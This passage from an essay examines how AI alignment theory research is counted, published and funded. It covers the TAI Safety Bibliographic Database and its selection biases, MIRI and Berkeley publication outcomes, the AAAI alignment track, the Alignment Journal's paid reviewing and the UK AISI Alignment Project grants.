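A few chosen pairs can mislead, so a full count would help. The closest thing to one for these years is the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. The database is meant to cover nearly all the formally written research that 17 organisations interested in safety produced from 2016 to 2020, about 360 items. It also includes about 570 other items from earlier years, other organisations and the web.

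The compilers sorted the items into conference papers, journal articles, manuscripts, books, theses and white papers. They split credit for each paper and its citations equally among the organisations behind it. A paper by Berkeley and DeepMind authors with 100 citations would give each organisation half a paper and 50 citations, regardless of who did most of the work.

CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, contributed the most technical papers. Apart from blog posts, MIRI's only entries for 2020 were papers it had released as preprints several years earlier, including *Cheating Death in Damascus*. That fits its decision to keep new results private. Citations were distributed so unevenly that the compilers needed enlarged charts to show the less cited organisations, and they warned that citations mostly measure how much people discuss a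 paper.

These counts are of limited use for comparing venues. The "conference paper" category includes everything in an academic conference's peer-reviewed proceedings, whether from the main track or a workshop. The database also doesn't record rejected submissions, so we can't tell whether an organisation with many manuscripts rarely submits them, is often rejected or is still waiting for decisions.

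Forum posts are even harder to compare. At one point the database held 358 web items, including 106 from the Alignment Forum and 38 from LessWrong, but the compilers called their selection of such posts haphazard. Google Scholar also doesn't count citations to forum posts, so an influential post on agent foundations could add nothing to MIRI's total.

Even the yearly totals are uncertain. The organisations' technical papers fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, but a count that also included blog posts and other web content rose from 125 to 161. Researchers might have been moving from conferences to blogs, but the compilers also suspected the pandemic and delays in reporting new papers. They said they had no convincing explanation.

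Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped Open Philanthropy assess MIRI in 2016, objected that the selection favoured large organisations such as DeepMind and CHAI. He pointed to two papers by Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student, on making image classifiers more reliable. The database included the one with DeepMind co-authors but left out the other, which came out in the same year and had four times as many citations, enough to easily top the list of most cited papers for 2019. Steinhardt thought this kind of omission was especially unfair to junior doctoral students, and admitted that he was biased because he had worked with some of them.

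One of the compilers replied that the bias was towards safety organisations, not large ones, and that small organisations were easier to cover because they tended to answer emails. The compilers had excluded papers that researchers would probably have written without any concern about transformative AI, because there were far too many relevant papers to include them all. The same compiler thought both of Hendrycks's papers were borderline but added the missing one, along with others that Steinhardt had suggested, and expected to drop them at the next review.

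Steinhardt still objected that compilers who have to guess at a paper's motives may rely on where its authors work. He imagined a small group at MIRI working on methods for proving that neural networks behave correctly. He thought the database would probably include the group's papers even if academics ignored them, while leaving out more successful university work on the same problem. The compiler agreed that this could happen, partly because MIRI would explain the connection to safety in its papers, and said that the MIRI work should then be left out too.

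This seems a serious problem for anyone measuring the effect of institutions. If an organisation's name helps to decide which papers count as safety research, the totals will partly reflect the compilers' assumptions. Leaving out university work on reliability makes safety organisations look more important, while leaving out unaffiliated theorists hides people who may have had the most trouble getting published.

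### Topic, mathematics, effort and people

The subject of a paper clearly matters across the field. A language model classified every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to mid-2026. Of the 2,328 safety papers, only 27 were about agent foundations, while 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. The model read only titles and abstracts, and nobody knows how many papers on agent foundations the conferences rejected, but the gap is too large for a few misclassified papers to explain.

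Topic explains much less within each pair, because *Corrigibility* and *The Off-Switch Game* were about the same danger, and the two papers on functional decision theory defended the same idea. Even if reviewers at large conferences generally prefer other subjects, something else must have made the difference within these pairs.

The choice of mathematics explains the off-switch papers' publication outcomes better than the authors' employers do. Orseau and Armstrong used standard learning algorithms, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small game whose solution resembles a known theorem. *Corrigibility* specified properties that a utility function should have, but nobody knew how to combine them. A reviewer could agree that the question was important and still ask what the paper had achieved. On this explanation, the outcomes would have been the same if the authors had exchanged employers.

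But employers can influence which mathematics a researcher chooses. Hadfield-Menell's advisers had spent years on inverse reinforcement learning, so he was likely to ask what a robot could infer from someone pressing the switch. MIRI's staff were free to look for cases where the standard models fail, and found one. If Soares had been a doctoral student in Berkeley's robotics group, he might well have written a paper more like Hadfield-Menell's. The mathematical explanation is therefore partly institutional, and we can't completely separate the two from the papers alone.

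Effort spent on submission is the easiest of these influences to underestimate. The Berkeley group took its paper from a workshop to a main track within a year. *Cheating Death in Damascus* spent about three years as a preprint before it appeared in a journal. MIRI's researchers mostly had no reason to be that patient. *Logical Induction* suggests that they could get even an unfamiliar idea through peer review when they made the effort.

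Quality may also explain part of the difference, since Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research. But MIRI also produced *Logical Induction* and the solution to the grain of truth problem, which weakens this explanation. The quality of its work seems to have varied a lot, and conference reviewers saw only what MIRI chose to submit.

People who choose a university may differ from those who choose a nonprofit. Hadfield-Menell's graduate fellowship suggests that he would have been a strong candidate for publication in any subject. But some researchers moved between these settings or worked in both. Armstrong wrote with both MIRI and DeepMind, Carey left MIRI for Oxford, and Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, went to CHAI. The groups' similarity makes it harder to believe that MIRI's researchers simply couldn't write for reviewers.

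### Cases against the institutional account

Four cases suggest that a paper's venue did not depend only on the institution behind it. MIRI got *Logical Induction* into TARK without a professor among the authors. Carey published his criticism of CIRL from MIRI as sole author. The grain of truth paper appeared at the same conference as DeepMind's work on interruptions, though Leike's university affiliation may have helped. DeepMind's later paper on theories of rational decision is listed only as a preprint, despite its university co-authors and the group's good publication record elsewhere.

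MIRI's output per person may not have been unusual either. In one rough comparison, it was about the same as that of Norwegian computer scientists, who each published around half a paper to one paper a year. This suggests that part of the contrast with Berkeley before 2018 came from MIRI's small size. The comparison counted peer-reviewed technical work of all kinds, so it doesn't show that MIRI's papers appeared in equally prestigious venues.

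The two close pairs fit the institutional account better. In one, the version with an academic philosopher as an added author became a journal article. In the other, Berkeley's work on the shutdown problem became a main-track paper. But in both cases the new authors also presented the argument differently. A cleaner test would need MIRI and a university group to submit nearly identical papers to the same conference, which neither had any reason to do.

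## Ways in that do not depend on one professor or one lab

Russell and DeepMind each offered salaries or student places, together with experienced co-authors and a subject that reviewers gradually came to recognise. Since 2021, funders and conference organisers have begun to offer some of these separately. A theorist who can get a grant or expert reviewers without a famous adviser or a job at a large lab depends less on any single institution.

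### An alignment track at AAAI

AAAI accepted *Agent Incentives* in its main track in 2021. AAAI added a special track on AI alignment for its 2025 conference (*Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*) and ran it again in 2026.

The alignment track could give theorists reviewers who already think the subject is worth studying. None of CIRL's four reviewers discussed the safety of advanced AI, but someone who reviews for an alignment track will expect to. The 2026 call, which the linguistics blog Language Log reprinted in its post *Alignment*, starts its list of topics with value alignment and how to model people's diverse preferences, so assistance games would fit easily.

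The timetable is less favourable to unfamiliar work. For the 2026 conference, AAAI set a full-paper deadline of 1 August 2025 and scheduled its first rejections for 12 September, more than three weeks before the remaining authors could respond to their reviews. A theorist whose reviewers misread a definition might therefore be rejected before having a chance to explain it.

Theorists also share the track with applied researchers. In dblp's index of the proceedings, *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), the first two papers under the track's heading propose a risk-aware alignment technique for language models and a way to find interpretable parts for explainable AI. The list is alphabetical, so these two papers aren't enough to judge the overall mix.

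The track's papers appear in a separate volume of the proceedings, volume 26 for AAAI (2025) and volume 44 for AAAI (2026), but they still carry the name of an established conference, which most hiring committees will recognise. A committee that looks more closely may wonder whether the special track is as selective as the main one.

### From a meeting of theorists to a journal

ILIAD is a series of conferences on the mathematics of alignment, held in Berkeley since 2024. Its topics include agent foundations and causal incentives. About 120 people attended the first conference, and the organisers later published nine workshop papers from it. In a retrospective, they acknowledged that publication had taken more than eight months. They had asked each submitting author to review two other randomly chosen papers, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

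Even a conference made up entirely of alignment theorists can easily give a paper unqualified reviewers. Suppose 25 authors submit one paper each and five of them work on decision theory. Each decision theory paper then has 24 possible reviewers, of whom four are qualified. If the organisers draw two reviewers at random, there is a 69% chance that neither is qualified.

The organisers of the 2025 meeting, ODYSSEY, offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They offered another $100 to the reviewer who wrote a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of an accepted paper's contribution and weaknesses. The Alignment Journal, which grew out of these meetings, puts the total at about $850 a paper.

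One of the accepted papers was by Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. He studied updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Demski asked when such an agent would trust itself enough not to rewrite its own way of deciding. He defined a "fair" decision problem, roughly one in which an agent is penalised only for its decisions, and proved that in certain fair problems, an agent that expects to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself.

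In the reviewer abstract, Daniel Herrmann warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, that the framework is tailored to this one theory, and that readers who want new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. But he explained that the definition of fairness could help people compare decision theories, which is hard because most ways of comparing them assume an answer to the question in dispute. A reviewer at a general conference would probably not have known that.

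In 2026 the new Alignment Journal began inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open to everyone in October. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. They ask whether a paper is correct, whether it advances understanding, and whether it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. They don't strictly require novelty.

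They also want more negative results, including attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the authors can explain. *Corrigibility* fits this description almost exactly. The policy also addresses much of Soares's complaint that no venue would publish a paper about becoming slightly less confused.

In *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), the managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, announced a journal for work that needs stricter assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't fit a machine-learning conference. The founders still worry about looking respectable. When a reader asked about very speculative philosophy, one of the organisers replied, "Even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning." The journal now welcomes decision theory, agent foundations and moral philosophy, but its editors will reject position essays that lack a strong technical or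 conceptual contribution. A theorist with an idea that isn't yet precise may still have to post it on a forum.

### What the journal pays for and what it gives up

The journal's main contribution is reviewers. Its editors can recruit them from any field, whereas a conference relies heavily on its own authors to review papers. Anyone can also volunteer to review a particular paper if the editors approve, so a paper can attract the person most interested in it, as a forum post does.

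The organisers planned to pay about $500 to $2,000 per review. In one version of the scheme, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for excellent work, plus $100 for each week the review is early and $300 for the reviewer abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, submitted two weeks early with the abstract, would earn $1,500 (2 × $500 + $200 + $300). The organisers thought $3,000 a paper was a reasonable average, since they estimate a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Some good reviewers can't accept the money, including most government researchers and foreign students on education visas.

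Authors get little anonymity, because they must post a preprint under their own names and the journal displays manuscripts during review. At ICLR, the gap between prestigious and less prestigious institutions appeared mainly among papers with preprints, so an unknown theorist may be more disadvantaged at this journal than at NeurIPS. In such a small field, though, many reviewers would guess the author anyway.

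If a manuscript passes the editors' first check but never appears in the journal, the public display lets readers infer that the reviewers rejected it or the authors withdrew it. This could discourage students who don't want a visible failure. But it would also let readers count how often nonprofits and universities submit theory and fail, which most conferences' records don't allow.

### Whether a new venue can earn the same standing

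The best argument for the journal is that its reviewers can judge the work. Acceptance by reviewers who understand updateless decision theory is better evidence about a paper on it than acceptance by three machine-learning researchers who have never studied it. Outsiders can also read the criticism in the reviewer abstracts, so they can rely less on the journal's reputation.

The senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now an associate professor at MIT, and Benjamin Van Roy, a professor at Stanford. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, is one of the advisers. The journal therefore gains credibility from several established academics, much as CHAI did from Russell, but it could continue without any one of them.

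The argument against it is that a small group who share the same assumptions may review each other's work too kindly. They can check a proof about an ideal agent without asking whether studying ideal agents helps us understand real AI systems. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted MIRI on that question. Donors interested in AI safety provide the money, and the organisers recognised that paying reviewers might look like another way for researchers to take it for themselves. One reader of MacKinlay and Riedel's announcement thought it was written more for the LessWrong community than for academics. MacKinlay and Riedel replied that this was how they talked and promised to write more conventionally.

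Herrmann's frank abstract suggests that insiders can be critical, though it is only one review. The editors also want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and will need them if the journal is to persuade anyone outside the field.

New journals sometimes succeed, and ILIAD's organisers point to *Quantum* and *SciPost Physics*, both founded within the past twenty years. But physicists already gave journals most of the credit, so *Quantum* only had to compete with other journals. An alignment journal must persuade computer scientists who count conference papers. Under a rule like the Technion's, which requires a paper at a top-graded conference, a student's paper in that journal would not count. *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal that partly inspired them, shut down.

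Unlike the ILIAD proceedings, the journal doesn't let authors publish the same work elsewhere, so they have to choose. In the earlier resubmission model, a preprint was worth 1 and each round of delay multiplied later success by 0.9. Suppose a main-track paper is worth 3 and the journal accepts half the manuscripts at each attempt, with rounds of the same length. The table shows how much a journal paper must be worth before an author should choose the journal.

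| Chance at the main track, per attempt | Value of submitting there | Journal paper must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The 50% is a guess, but the pattern doesn't depend much on it. An author with little chance of acceptance at a large conference should choose the journal even if employers value it barely more than a preprint, while one with an average chance should choose it only if employers value it almost as much as NeurIPS. The journal will therefore attract the neglected theory its editors want, but many of the papers that could raise its standing will go elsewhere. The editors will consider substantially extended versions of conference papers, which should help a little.

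A new safety venue may also attract very little theory. The proceedings of IASEAI, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, appear on AAAI's website, where a search returns 58 items. They include a study of which tasks people want robots to do and a method for protecting privacy in language models.

### Public money

The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025, offers researchers grants. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7.5% of applications, so these grants were much harder to get than a place at NeurIPS. The fund reached £27 million, or at most £450,000 per project on average. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of it.

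UK AISI chose the priorities in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* partly to fill gaps, concentrating on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The Alignment Project's awardees include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will apply the theory of rules, incentives and information to controlling AI. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project by Van Roy to model mathematically how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system.

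These professors already have students and reputations, and know how to publish. The grant gives them a reason to use some of those advantages for alignment research. If even a few continue that research, the field will have several senior sponsors where it used to have very few.

The scheme is much less helpful to people without an institution. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that the lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host organisation, so most doctoral students can't lead a project. Independent researchers can apply, but AISI usually pairs them with an organisation that receives and manages the money. Applicants without evidence of successful work in the field are less likely to win funding.

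Shortlisted applicants got some of the help a good adviser gives. For about three weeks, an AISI researcher commented on their methods, feasibility and budget. That researcher took no part in the final assessment. But a grant can pay a doctoral student only for the length of a project, usually 6 to 24 months, which is shorter than a four-year doctorate. AISI also accepts code, prototypes or experiments as results, so a winner may never submit a paper. Applicants were due to hear the outcome in November 2025, and it's too early to judge the scheme by its publications.

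AISI first said that another round of grants would open in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. AISI still expects to offer other academic grants. A professor can't plan a research group around one such grant, whereas CHAI started with five years of funding.

### Another professor: Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon

Vincent Conitzer's group is a source of students and co-authors. When he moved from Duke to Carnegie Mellon University, he founded the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) with a $3 million gift from the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, added $500,000 for 2021 to 2025. The foundation's *Announcements* invited applications for a postdoctoral post and encouraged prospective students to apply to Carnegie Mellon's doctoral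 programme in computer science.

Like CHAI, this arrangement combines a respected professor, philanthropic money and an existing degree programme. It still depends on one person, but a student who wants to work on decision theory no longer has to rely on Russell or MIRI.

Conitzer's subject overlaps with MIRI's. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prof. Vincent Conitzer*, he argues that AI agents can be designed to be fundamentally unlike human ones, and that many intuitions about game theory and decision theory fail for such agents. For example, suppose two agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other agent does, so standard game theory recommends it. But if both agents run the same program and must make the same choice, they get either 3 each or 1 each, and cooperating looks better.

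This is close to the problem of the man in Damascus, where the man's decision and Death's prediction depend on the same reasoning. Conitzer presents it as a software design question and starts from established work in philosophy and game theory. A reviewer who thinks functional decision theory is eccentric could still see the need for a theory of how two copies of a program should cooperate.

### Theorists outside universities and large labs

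The Cooperative AI Foundation has since invited independent as well as academic researchers to apply for up to $300,000, or up to $1 million in a higher tier (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*). Applicants had to study risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents, which would suit a game theorist better than someone working on logical uncertainty.

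Vanessa Kosoy has worked on alignment theory outside both universities and large labs. A former research associate at MIRI, she now works at the research organisations ALTER and CORAL. With Alexander Appel she developed infra-Bayesianism, a generalisation of the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty. It is meant, among other things, to handle cases where the truth is not among the possibilities a learner considers. Carey's robot had this problem when its designers left out the true value of −20.

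Kosoy, who came from MIRI, is also a senior editor of the Alignment Journal and has the same authority over its decisions as Hadfield-Menell. Professors who want to publish there may now need to convince Kosoy.
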